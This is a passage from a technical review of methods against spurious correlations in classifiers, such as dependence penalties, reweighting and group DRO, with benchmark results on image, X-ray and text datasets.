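| Causal | Selection only, purely spurious | Conditional independence |

The theorem gives no condition for a causal task with both a common cause and selection. A developer also cannot find the right row by counting how often each label occurs with each attribute value, because all three cases can produce the same counts. Choosing the row requires knowing how people collected and labelled the data.

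These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. The earlier classifier based on left-facing birds illustrates one reason. Another is that training data may omit some values of the attribute, so predictions that are independent of "pond or forest" could still change on a beach. A variable missing from the assumed causal structure can also hide the attribute's effect if it influences both the attribute and the input.

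The theorem also assumes that X_A^⊥ and the attribute have no further common cause. If upbeat reviewers also preferred certain topics, topic would be associated with tone even though tone does not affect it. The penalty would then discourage the model from using topic as well. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards too much information in such cases.

### When an invariant predictor is the best choice

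Conditional independence protects accuracy when the association changes, and Makar and D'Amour give a simple proof for anti-causal tasks. Let R(a, y) be the average loss on examples with attribute a and label y. The overall loss is

R = Σ_y P(Y = y) · [P(A = 0 | Y = y) R(0, y) + P(A = 1 | Y = y) R(1, y)]

Suppose the association between A and Y changes, but the share of each label and the appearance of the images in each group stay the same. Then only the probabilities of A given Y change. Conditional independence makes R(0, y) equal to R(1, y), so these probabilities no longer affect the result.

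Veitch and colleagues prove a related result. In an anti-causal task, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training distribution also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on a new distribution with the same causal structure and the same share of each label. For causal tasks, the result also requires the association to be purely spurious.

A causal task with a common cause also requires the assumption that the common cause adds to the label without changing the effect of the core features. For example, product type might add a fixed number of helpfulness votes. If readers valued detail in clothing reviews but not in book reviews, the best weight on detail would depend on the mix of products, and a model could not learn the best weight for one mix from training data with another.

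Veitch and colleagues compare predictors by their loss on the worst distribution compatible with the causal structure. Under the conditions above, if the association is purely spurious and each attribute value occurs with more than one label, the best invariant predictor is also the best worst-case predictor. If the association is not purely spurious, a predictor that uses the attribute may do better. For example, a tone that leads to longer and more helpful reviews is useful everywhere, but an invariant predictor doesn't use that information.

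Judging a classifier by its worst case is a demanding standard. If the share of birds on their usual background fell from 90% to 85%, the background classifier would still be more accurate than the bird classifier, at 85% versus 80%. The bird classifier has the higher average accuracy only when that share falls below 80%. A developer who expects small changes and does not mind errors on rare groups may reasonably prefer a weak penalty or none.

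### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested these predictions by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on each task. They used MMD for both penalties.

One experiment used Amazon clothing reviews, with the star rating as the label. The task is anti-causal because people write a review to explain their rating. For each review, the researchers drew a random yes-or-no attribute and marked the words "the" and "a" to show its value, for instance by adding a string of x's. In the training data, label and attribute agreed 30% of the time, so the marks were useful for prediction. When the researchers then switched the marks in each review, the predicted rating changed in 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal penalty.

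A strong marginal penalty could also make predictions stable, but only with a large loss of accuracy, which is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's bound. If label and attribute are each evenly split, 70% of the reviews with one kind of mark and 30% of those with the other have a high rating. A predictor that satisfies marginal independence must then be wrong at least 20% of the time. The conditional penalty had little effect on accuracy.

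Two further experiments used the sentiment of real reviews as the attribute, with star ratings as a proxy. The anti-causal task was to predict whether a product belonged to the "Clothing" category, and the causal task was to predict whether readers found the review helpful. To test sensitivity to sentiment, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal structure reduced sensitivity in both tasks. On the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without a penalty. The reversed dependence seen in the bird example could plausibly explain this increase.

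The team also varied the association between sentiment and label in the test data. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the association moved away from its training value, and on the causal task it dropped below chance when the association was strongly reversed. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy under these changes but lowered accuracy on data like the training set.

MultiNLI is anti-causal because crowdworkers wrote each second sentence to fit an assigned label. On this dataset, the conditional penalty clearly raised worst-group accuracy and reduced average accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve on standard training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every input, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero. Developers have to find a useful penalty strength by experiment because the theory does not determine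 it.

These results support the theory's main prediction, that which penalty works better depends on the causal structure. But they come from one type of language model, and the researchers set the strength of the association in the review experiments. Replacing adjectives is also a crude way to change sentiment, since it may alter how helpful a review is.

### Reweighting before a marginal penalty

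Makar and colleagues reweight the data before applying a marginal penalty. In the 100 photographs, their weights u are about 0.56 for birds on their usual background and 5 for the rest, so each group counts as 25 images. After weighting, half the birds on each background are waterbirds, and Zhao and Gordon's bound falls to zero. The perfect classifier satisfies marginal independence in the weighted data, so the penalty no longer conflicts with accuracy.

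Their theory covers anti-causal tasks in which the label and the attribute do not cause each other and occur in every combination. It also assumes that the label affects the input only through core features that a model can recover exactly from it. Under these assumptions, the best predictor for the balanced data uses only the core features, and no other risk-invariant predictor has a lower loss.

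With unlimited data, reweighting alone would therefore be enough. But real data are limited, and the ten unusual photographs carry half the total weight, so a few odd images can strongly affect training. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σu)² / Σu², the 100 weighted images are equivalent to only about 36 equally weighted ones. The penalty helps by ruling out models that use the background.

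For linear models, Makar and colleagues estimate this gain by bounding how far the training loss can fall below the true loss. Let W be the maximum length of the weight vector and n the number of examples, drawn from balanced data. Let B_s be the maximum size of an input along the direction that separates the average water image from the average land image, and B_c its maximum size in all other directions. The main term in the bound is

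W √(B_c² + B_s²) / √n without the penalty, and W B_c / √n with the penalty fully enforced.

If B_s = 4 and B_c = 3, the bounds are 5W/√n and 3W/√n. Without a penalty, reaching the smaller bound would take about 2.8 times as many examples. Because both are upper bounds, the comparison suggests a gain but doesn't prove one. It does explain why a penalty might help even when label and attribute are unrelated in training.

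Experimental support for this idea was mixed. Makar and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds from gulls and warblers and trained networks on balanced data. The penalised networks beat the unpenalised ones when the backgrounds were clearly recognisable, but all methods did about equally well on a fuller set of backgrounds, many of them ambiguous.

Makar and D'Amour point out that marginal independence in weighted data does not guarantee conditional independence. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of each kind of bird on water and 70% on land. If the groups are the same size, it predicts "waterbird" half the time on both backgrounds, but it still recognises a larger share of waterbirds on water than on land. Penalising the representation instead of the final prediction can prevent this. If the label is a function of the representation, and the representation is independent of the background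 in the balanced data, then the representation and label are jointly independent of the background, so the representation is also independent of the background given the label.

Makar and colleagues tested their method on CheXpert with patients' sex as the attribute. In training, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. In the shifted test set, 50% of each sex had pneumonia, while the unshifted test set matched the training data. The table shows the average AUC over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

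| Method | Shifted test data | Unshifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| Conditional penalty, no reweighting | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.05) |
| Marginal penalty, no reweighting | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Reweighting alone | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.01) |
| Standard training | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| V-REx | 0.57 (0.036) | 0.60 (0.038) |

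Compared with reweighting alone, the most informative baseline, adding the penalty raised AUC on the shifted data from 0.69 to 0.75, a gain of about three standard errors, and barely lowered it on the unshifted data. Reweighting also mattered, because the same penalty without weights gave AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75.

Standard training scored only 0.71 on unshifted data, with a large standard error, although a model free to use sex should do best there. This suggests that training went badly in some runs, so the table probably overstates the method's advantage over standard training. In the later X-ray experiment by Makar and D'Amour, standard training had the highest AUC on unshifted data, as expected, and its performance fell quickly as the association weakened.

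In both X-ray studies, the conditional penalty did worse than reweighting with a marginal penalty, although theory supports either in this setting. This is likely because dependence within each label is hard to estimate from a small batch. On the gulls and warblers, the conditional penalty had much lower accuracy with batches of 16. Reweighting avoids splitting the batch, but very skewed data give extreme weights, which also make its estimates unstable. Makar and D'Amour suggest measuring the conditional penalty on both training and validation data, and switching to the weighted marginal penalty if the two values differ widely.

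Reweighting also depends on the assumed causal structure. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) shows that balancing label and attribute is not the same as removing the causal link between them, and that the balanced data may not fit the causal graph that motivated the penalty. Suppose the hospital is not recorded, but it affects the image and is associated with both sex and disease. Making sex and disease independent may leave hospital and disease associated, so the model could still use traces of the hospital. The paper therefore advises against balancing data by default.

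### One condition for all anti-causal problems

Kavak and colleagues argue that, in anti-causal tasks, developers do not need to work out how each unwanted attribute became associated with the label. Their framework, the Standard Anti-Causal Model, covers three kinds of attribute. An attribute can be a common cause of the label and the input, as when age affects both the risk of Alzheimer's disease and the appearance of a brain scan. Selection can also create the association. For example, a disease and an unrelated risk factor can become associated in hospital data if both make people more likely to enter hospital. Finally, the attribute can be a mediator, which means the label causes it and it then affects the input. A collapsed lung, for instance, leads doctors to insert a chest drain, which shows on the X-ray. A model that relies on the drain would miss untreated patients.

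The framework takes the difference between a model's predictions for ill and healthy patients and splits it into the parts that come from the disease's own effect on the image, from mediators, and from common causes or selection. Kavak and colleagues call a predictor causally stable if the parts from mediators and from common causes or selection are zero. They prove that this holds if

Ŷ ⊥ B | Y

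where B contains all the unwanted attributes together. A constant predictor also satisfies the condition, so they add a second theorem. Among predictors that satisfy it, the one that best fits the labels also has the largest effect through the stable path.

For common causes and selection, this agrees with Veitch and colleagues, who also require conditional independence in every anti-causal case. The main addition is mediators, which Veitch and colleagues excluded by assuming that label and attribute do not cause each other. They found the condition necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, whereas Kavak and colleagues prove it sufficient for causal stability, a weaker goal. For example, the classifier based on left-facing birds is causally stable with respect to the background because its average behaviour is the same on water and land, but changing the background reverses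 every one of its answers.

Whether a mediator is unwanted is a matter of judgement. Many effects of a disease are good evidence of it, so penalizing them would discard useful information. Kavak and colleagues let developers leave stable mediators out of B, but developers cannot use the theorem to identify which ones are stable.

The guarantee also requires overlap. If every training patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, the data could not separate the two. Developers must also have recorded all the relevant attributes. If some were not recorded, Kavak and colleagues argue that enforcing the condition on the recorded ones is still the best available approximation, provided the input contains nothing the model could use as a stand-in for the others.

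They tested this with computer-generated shapes, for which they could produce the counterfactual images. The task was to tell large shapes from small ones, with horizontal and vertical position as unwanted attributes. Penalising both positions almost eliminated their effect on predictions. Penalising only horizontal position reduced the effect of both, but some dependence remained. The experiment supports penalising whatever attributes are available, although two positions in a simple image are a much easier case than the unrecorded differences between hospitals.

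Puli and colleagues objected in earlier work that conditional independence can be too restrictive, because the most informative representation may have to depend on the unwanted attribute. For example, Makar and D'Amour note that heart conditions look very different in recordings of children and adults, so a model may need to infer a patient's age to read the recording correctly. Kavak and colleagues reply that they penalise only the final prediction, which leaves the internal layers free to use age. This answers the objection about representations, but the condition can still reduce accuracy. If a disease is easier to detect in adults, the model can give both groups the same distribution of predictions only by becoming less accurate for adults or somehow more accurate for children.

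### The same choice in fairness research

When the attribute is a protected characteristic such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance becomes counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person's prediction would have been the same if that characteristic had been different. Veitch and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity (marginal independence) in some causal structures and equalized odds (conditional independence) in others. They leave open the ethical question of whether to choose a fairness definition based on the causal structure.

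Makar and D'Amour show that in their anti-causal setting, the most accurate predictor for the training distribution generally violates equalized odds, so enforcing equalized odds reduces accuracy on that distribution. But the best risk-invariant predictor satisfies equalized odds, so this form of fairness doesn't conflict with accuracy if the goal is accuracy that holds when the association changes. Demographic parity does conflict with that predictor whenever the disease is more common in one sex. In the X-ray experiment, models whose loss varied less across test sets also came closer to equalized odds, but not to demographic parity.

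*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the correspondence to a third definition, calibration. Calibration requires that, among people with the same prediction, each label is equally common for every value of the attribute (Y ⊥ A | Ŷ).

| Source of the bias | Example | Condition equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
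|---|---|---|
| The attribute affects how people record the label | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity |
| Label and attribute affect who enters the data | Illness and social status affect who has lab tests | Equalized odds |
| Input and attribute affect who enters the data | Financial history and a protected characteristic affect who uses a bank | Calibration |

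Calibration and equalized odds can conflict. The classifier that is right for 80% of every group satisfies equalized odds on the 100 photographs. It labels 37 birds on water as waterbirds, 36 of them correctly, and 13 birds on land, only 4 of them correctly. A prediction of "waterbird" is therefore right 97% of the time on water and 31% on land. Zhao and Gordon recount earlier work proving that no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can satisfy both conditions when the label is more common for one value of the attribute.

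The equivalences in the table need stronger assumptions than the one-way implications in Veitch and colleagues. The association must be purely spurious, and the attribute must share no common cause with the input or the label. Anthis and Veitch also assume that causal effects never cancel exactly, which excludes cases like the classifier based on left-facing birds. This assumption is reasonable for most processes in nature but less so for a penalised network, because any cancellation that lowers measured dependence also lowers the penalty.

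Counterfactual fairness is also harder to define for people than for image backgrounds. An editor can paste a duck onto a field, but if we ask how a model would have treated a Black defendant had he been white, it is unclear what to change. Anthis and Veitch ask whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood or had the same education, and they leave the question open. Makar and D'Amour avoid it by requiring only that a model's average loss stay the same when the association changes, which researchers can test without specifying how anyone's life would have been different.

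## Do dependence penalties improve accuracy where the shortcut fails?

In most published comparisons, the best dependence penalty gives much higher accuracy than standard training on data where the spurious correlation is absent or reversed. But the penalties rank differently from study to study, and they often beat well-tuned alternatives by only a percentage point or two.

### Accuracy when the correlation is reversed or removed

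Müller and colleagues sampled CheXpert so that patients' sex matched the diagnosis of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in 95% of the training images. Each common combination of sex and diagnosis had 10,400 images, and each rare one had 546. In a second task, the label was whether a handwritten digit was 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, and the spurious attribute was stroke thickness.

The team tested each model on new data with the same correlation as the training data, with no correlation, and with the correlation reversed. The baseline was the same network without a penalty. For rebalancing, the team repeated images from the rare groups during training. The figures are AUC for X-rays and accuracy for digits, averaged over five training runs.

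| Method | X-rays: same | None | Reversed | Digits: same | None | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.458 | 98.2% | 86.4% | 79.3% |
| Rebalancing | – | 0.900 | 0.798 | – | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Mutual information (MINE) | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.877 | 93.5% | 91.6% | 94.2% |
| Adversary | 0.955 | 0.849 | 0.674 | 97.6% | 92.5% | 89.7% |
| Distance correlation | 0.983 | 0.830 | 0.534 | 98.4% | 91.2% | 87.1% |

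The X-ray baseline did worse than chance when the correlation was reversed. MINE nearly doubled the baseline's AUC in that setting but lowered it by about 0.05 on data like the training set. Rebalancing, which involves no penalty, did better than both the adversary and distance correlation. On the digits, MINE again did best under reversal, but the adversary did better than rebalancing and had the highest accuracy when there was no correlation. Müller and colleagues give no measure of spread, so gaps as small as 91.6% against 91.5% mean little.

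MINE's digit scores also hint at the reversed dependence that a marginal penalty can cause. The penalty pushes the digit and thickness parts of the representation to be independent, although digit and thickness are strongly associated in training. Half of the uncorrelated test images follow the training pattern, compared with 5% of the reversed ones. If the images are otherwise equally hard, MINE's accuracies on the two test sets imply that it classified about 89% of the images that follow the pattern correctly and 94% of those that break it. The same calculation gives 94% and 79% for the baseline.

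Kavak and colleagues compared nine methods on six datasets, and trained on biased data in each case:

- In dSprites, the model predicts a number that determines a shape's height in the image. The shape's horizontal position is the spurious attribute.
- In Blob, the model predicts a number that determines the brightness of one spot, while the brightness of a second spot is spurious.
- In YaleB, the label is the direction a face is turned, and the attribute is the direction of the light.
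- In FairFace, the label is a person's sex as annotators recorded it, and the attribute is skin tone.
- Their version of Waterbirds has equal numbers of each kind of bird, with 90% on the usual background.
- MultiNLI has its usual labels and negation words.

The first two columns below give R², the share of the label's variance that the model explains. The next three give balanced accuracy (accuracy computed for each label, then averaged) on unbiased test data. The last gives worst-group accuracy. Each ± is a standard deviation across runs.

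| Method | dSprites | Blob | YaleB | FairFace | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.417 ± 0.037 | 0.281 ± 0.017 | 0.607 ± 0.012 | 0.744 ± 0.010 | 0.730 ± 0.032 | 0.616 ± 0.010 |
| DISCOₘ | 0.688 ± 0.018 | 0.759 ± 0.015 | 0.804 ± 0.027 | 0.860 ± 0.006 | 0.867 ± 0.009 | 0.751 ± 0.007 |
| sDISCO | 0.687 ± 0.016 | 0.751 ± 0.014 | 0.770 ± 0.012 | 0.850 ± 0.010 | 0.874 ± 0.008 | 0.760 ± 0.007 |
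| CIRCE | 0.606 ± 0.021 | 0.748 ± 0.015 | 0.681 ± 0.026 | 0.822 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.010 | 0.516 ± 0.069 |
| HSCIC | 0.568 ± 0.033 | 0.470 ± 0.022 | 0.708 ± 0.035 | 0.748 ± 0.013 | 0.853 ± 0.012 | 0.716 ± 0.020 |
| Conditional MMD | – | – | – | 0.824 ± 0.006 | 0.853 ± 0.019 | 0.627 ± 0.007 |
| Adversary | 0.467 ± 0.034 | 0.647 ± 0.046 | 0.692 ± 0.011 | 0.846 ± 0.006 | 0.845 ± 0.017 | 0.356 ± 0.058 |
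| Group DRO | – | – | – | 0.840 ± 0.012 | 0.865 ± 0.009 | 0.755 ± 0.010 |
| IRM | – | – | – | 0.821 ± 0.017 | 0.858 ± 0.009 | 0.738 ± 0.008 |
| Fishr | – | – | – | 0.727 ± 0.004 | 0.814 ± 0.012 | 0.645 ± 0.017 |

The best penalty clearly beat standard training on every dataset. For the first five, Kavak and colleagues also trained networks on unbiased data to see how well the task could be done. DISCOₘ closed 53% (YaleB) to 80% (dSprites) of the gap between standard training and those networks.

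No method was best on every dataset. DISCOₘ had the highest average on four, although its lead on Blob was smaller than the spread between runs. CIRCE was best on Waterbirds and sDISCO on MultiNLI. Group DRO, which trains on the worst group's loss, came within 0.01 of sDISCO on both of those datasets. It has no scores on the first three datasets because their attributes are continuous and do not divide the data into groups. Dependence penalties still work without groups, which is a practical reason to use them.

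### Which measure works best?

Distance correlation was the weakest penalty in Müller and colleagues' X-ray experiment, but the DISCO methods, which are also based on it, did best overall in Kavak and colleagues' study. This may be because Müller and colleagues penalised marginal dependence within the representation, while Kavak and colleagues penalised conditional dependence of the prediction. Batch size may also have mattered. A batch of 64 X-rays held only about three images that broke the pattern, whereas a batch of 900 digits held about 45, and distance correlation did much better on the digits.

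Results for adversaries vary even more. An adversary came close to the best method on FairFace but fell far below standard training on MultiNLI. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary on attribute values inferred from a standard model's predictions. Its worst-group accuracy was 37.4% on Waterbirds and 28.1% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for standard training. They suggest that the adversary made the representations of the two attribute values alike without regard to the label. If so, this is another case of a marginal penalty on unbalanced data.

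MMD shows the same contrast. In *Change is Hard*, a version that ignores the label when comparing attribute values raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 83.9% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 62.6% to 24.4% on CelebA. Conditional MMD beat standard training on all three datasets where Kavak and colleagues tested it, though barely on MultiNLI, where Veitch and colleagues had found a clear gain.

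The comparison by Kavak and colleagues best isolates the choice of measure, because conditional MMD, HSCIC, CIRCE and DISCO are all designed to enforce the same condition on the prediction. CIRCE ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on MultiNLI, so these results do not support a general ranking.

A further test on dSprites suggests why methods with the same aim differ. When Kavak and colleagues moved shapes sideways, predictions changed by an average of 0.058 for sDISCO, 0.064 for HSCIC and CIRCE, and 0.084 for the adversary, compared with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the label. They then changed the shapes' heights and measured how well predictions followed, which gave an R² of 0.72 for sDISCO, 0.60 for HSCIC, 0.59 for CIRCE and 0.48 for the adversary. HSCIC and CIRCE therefore removed nearly as much dependence as sDISCO but lost more information about the label.

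### Adding a penalty to group DRO

Park and colleagues built SCER on group DRO. It penalises differences between the average representations of different attribute values and rewards differences between those of different labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs. In MetaShift, the task is to classify images as cats or dogs, and the spurious attribute is whether the background is indoor or outdoor. In this version of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 80% of the training images, and a model using shape alone can again reach only about 75% accuracy.

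| Dataset | Standard training | MMD | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 83.9 ± 1.4 | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 91.2 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 24.4 ± 2.0 | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 90.4 ± 0.1 | 91.4 ± 0.1 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 85.9 ± 0.7 | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 85.4 ± 0.4 | 86.7 ± 0.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 30.9 ± 2.7 | 27.5 ± 7.0 | 73.1 ± 0.1 | 67.3 ± 0.2 | 73.6 ± 0.2 |
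| CivilComments | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 54.5 ± 1.4 | 70.6 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 0.2 | 74.0 ± 1.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.2 | 76.8 ± 0.5 |

SCER scores highest on all six datasets. It leads group DRO by 12.6 points on Waterbirds but by only 0.5 to 3.4 points on the others. Most of the Waterbirds lead comes from a weak group DRO baseline. When Park and colleagues compared SCER with published results for group DRO with early stopping, using that study's set-up, SCER led by 1.0 point on Waterbirds (91.7% against 90.7%), 1.3 on CelebA, 4.4 on MultiNLI and 2.5 on a four-group version of CivilComments.

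The penalty helped more when the correlation was extreme. When colour matched the label in 90% of Colored MNIST training images, SCER scored 73.0% and group DRO 72.7%. At 99%, SCER scored 56.0% and group DRO 38.7%. When one of the four groups was missing, SCER scored 59.6% and group DRO 44.1%. Overlap fails in the last experiment, but digits with the other label still appeared in both colours, so the data contained some evidence of how colour affects an image.

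SCER has two terms, a penalty on attribute differences and a reward for label differences. Park and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy with each term switched off. On Colored MNIST with a 95% correlation, it was 70.7% with neither term, 71.6% with either one alone and 72.8% with both. On CelebA, it rose from 89.0% to 91.1% with only the penalty and to 91.0% with only the reward. The best combination added only 0.3 points. Much of the gain on CelebA therefore does not require penalising dependence on the attribute.

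*Elastic Representation* (2025) provides further evidence for this, using a penalty that limits the overall size of the representation and does not refer to the attribute. Combined with group DRO, the penalty matched SCER's worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on CelebA, though with more variation between runs.

SCER requires a group label for each example, but these labels can sometimes be inferred. Park and colleagues inferred them with an existing method that searches for a split of the data on which a standard model behaves inconsistently. On Colored MNIST, when the inferred groups agreed with the true ones more than 95% of the time, SCER reached an average test accuracy of 72.6% (± 5.5), against 68.2% (± 7.0) for group DRO. When agreement was about 70%, SCER scored 65.1% and group DRO 54.6%. SCER tolerated errors in the group labels better than group DRO did, at least on this dataset.

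### Does less information about the attribute mean higher accuracy?

If these penalties work by removing information about the attribute, models that contain less of that information should do better in the worst group. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained to sort coloured digits into five classes. As they raised the share of training images in which colour matched the class, worst-group accuracy fell, the mutual information between the representation and the colour rose, and the information about the digit fell.

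They also proved a theorem. Let the alignment distance be the average distance between the representations of two examples with the same label but different attributes. Then, for each label,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B · C · (alignment distance) + sampling error

where B limits the size of the final layer's weights and C limits how fast the loss changes with the model's scores. If the alignment distance is small, the worst group cannot do much worse than average.

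A large alignment distance does not imply that a model's predictions depend on the background. Suppose a representation has one coordinate for the bird and one for the background, and the final layer gives the background a weight of zero. The background is fully recoverable from the representation and the alignment distance is large, but the background doesn't affect any prediction. The coloured-digit experiment also does not isolate the effect of information about colour, because strengthening the correlation changed the information about both the colour and the digit, and losing information about the digit would lower accuracy by itself.

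Some evidence favours removing information about the shortcut. On the Waterbirds dataset, Correct-N-Contrast trains a network to give similar representations to birds of the same kind on different backgrounds, and different representations to different kinds of bird on the same background. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing these pairs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.3% to 82.2%, 86.1% and 88.5% as estimated information about the background fell from 4.84 to 1.60, 0.16 and 0.02 on the paper's scale. The information about the bird hardly changed.

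Yet minimising the alignment distance directly did not help further. It cut the distance from 6.02 to 2.16, but the information about the background was much higher, at 3.27. The published table gives this variant a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% and an average accuracy of 82.3%. Worst-group accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy, so the two figures are probably swapped. If so, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.3%.

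The experiments by Müller and colleagues point both ways. They tested how well a simple classifier could recover the attribute from the part of the representation meant for the label, where 50% is chance. For the X-rays, the methods that left less information about sex also did better under reversal, in exactly the same order, from MINE (56.4%) to the baseline (76.5%). For the digits, this order broke down:

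| Method | Thickness recovered | Accuracy with correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.8% | 79.3% |
| Rebalancing | 70.6% | 88.4% |
| Distance correlation | 57.8% | 87.1% |

Rebalancing raised accuracy by nine points without removing any measurable information about thickness. Distance correlation removed much of that information, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Similarly, last-layer retraining on Waterbirds leaves the representation unchanged, yet its worst-group accuracy of 91.0% is almost the same as SCER's.

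Removing shortcut information from the representation can therefore help, but it is not necessary if the final layer can learn to ignore that information. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) builds on this idea by training a classifier to be insensitive to shortcuts that may remain in the representation. *BiasFlow* (2026) warns that high worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network's representation has become invariant to the attribute.

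### Tuning, validation data and baselines

Kavak and colleagues tried at least as many settings for most competing methods as for their own. They tried 36 combinations for each DISCO method and for the adversary, 40 each for IRM and Fishr, 48 for conditional MMD, 108 for HSCIC and 125 for CIRCE. They suggest that CIRCE's larger search may explain its lead on Waterbirds.

Trying more settings does not guarantee finding a good one. As the penalty weight λ approaches zero, training with any penalty approaches standard training, so a well-tuned penalty should not do much worse than standard training on the score used to choose it. On MultiNLI, Kavak and colleagues chose models by worst-group accuracy, yet CIRCE and the adversary fell 10 and 26 points below standard training. Either the weakest settings were still too strong or training was unstable, so both scores probably understate what the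 methods can do.

Coding errors can also change a method's scores and ranking. While revising their paper, Kavak and colleagues found a mistake in their sDISCO code. Correcting it raised sDISCO's score on YaleB from 0.694 to 0.770 and lowered its score on Blob from 0.788 to 0.751. On MultiNLI, its score rose from 0.730 to 0.760, which moved it from below group DRO to first place.

The data used to choose a model also affect the results. Kavak and colleagues used unbiased validation data for five datasets, and Park and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy. Both require examples of the rare groups with recorded attributes, which a developer could instead use for training. *Change is Hard* found that successful methods relied on group information for model selection, although selecting by accuracy on the worst-performing label, which needs no recorded attributes, worked surprisingly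 well.

Müller and colleagues made the test harder by choosing models on validation data with the same 95% correlation as the training data. This favours models that use the shortcut, and may partly explain why distance correlation changed so little on the X-rays. MINE's result is more impressive given this disadvantage.

Park and colleagues and Kavak and colleagues both tested their own methods. Müller and colleagues proposed no new method, but three of them had earlier published one based on minimising mutual information, the approach that performed best in their comparison. Authors may tune a method they know well more skilfully than its rivals. Elastic Representation, for instance, reached 88.8% on Waterbirds in its own paper, but it scored 72.1% when Park and colleagues ran it on MetaShift, ten points below standard training. The method may transfer poorly, or it may have needed different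 settings.

Published results for the same baseline differ by more than most of the claimed improvements. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.6% in *Change is Hard*, 89.9% in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and 90.7% in the early-stopping results. Tuning could easily explain a lead of one or two points over group DRO, but it is unlikely to explain gains over standard training as large as those on the reversed X-rays.

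## Do rebalancing and other remedies do as well?

Rebalancing methods such as group DRO usually do about as well as the best dependence penalties, and need less tuning, when every training example has a recorded attribute with only a few possible values. These methods have problems when the rare groups contain only a few examples, when the attribute is continuous, or when nobody recorded it.

### Group DRO

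Standard training gives each group influence in proportion to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the Waterbirds training images, so at the start of training they contribute about 1% of the loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g R_g(θ)

where R_g is the average loss on group g. This also protects against any change in the group proportions, because the loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of their losses and cannot exceed the largest of them.

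Training on the worst group alone would be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight q_g for each group and update the model on all of them. Each step first changes the weights and then the parameters:

q_g ← q_g exp(η R_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η R_h)

θ ← θ − α Σ_g q_g ∇R_g(θ)

Here η sets how fast the weights change, and α is the learning rate. Suppose both rare groups have a loss of 2.0, both common groups have a loss of 0.1, and all four weights start at 0.25. If the losses stayed at these values for 100 steps with η = 0.01, each rare group's weight would grow to e^1.9 ≈ 6.7 times that of a common group. The two rare groups would then have 87% of the total weight. The weights stop changing once the groups' losses are equal.

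A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with group DRO to that point on CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with standard training. Accuracy reached 86.7% with a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights and 88.3% with early stopping. On Waterbirds, the three figures were 76.9%, 84.6% and 86.0%. The penalty and early stopping both keep the network from memorising the rare examples.

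Models also tend to generalise worse on small groups than on large ones with the same training loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and the developer chooses C. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

### Balancing the data

Rebalancing sets each group's influence before training. Reweighting weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Balanced sampling draws from every group equally often, which has the same effect on average.

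Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. That leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA and 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs in MultiNLI. Yet Idrissi and colleagues (2022) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that subsampling and reweighting could match specialised methods on the common benchmarks, with faster training and no extra settings. Subsampling can also work for large networks that memorise the rare examples, where reweighting may fail.

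Balancing the data means the background no longer helps predict the label, but a model trained on a small sample may still rely on it. Makar and colleagues therefore combined reweighting with an MMD penalty.

### Retraining only the last layer

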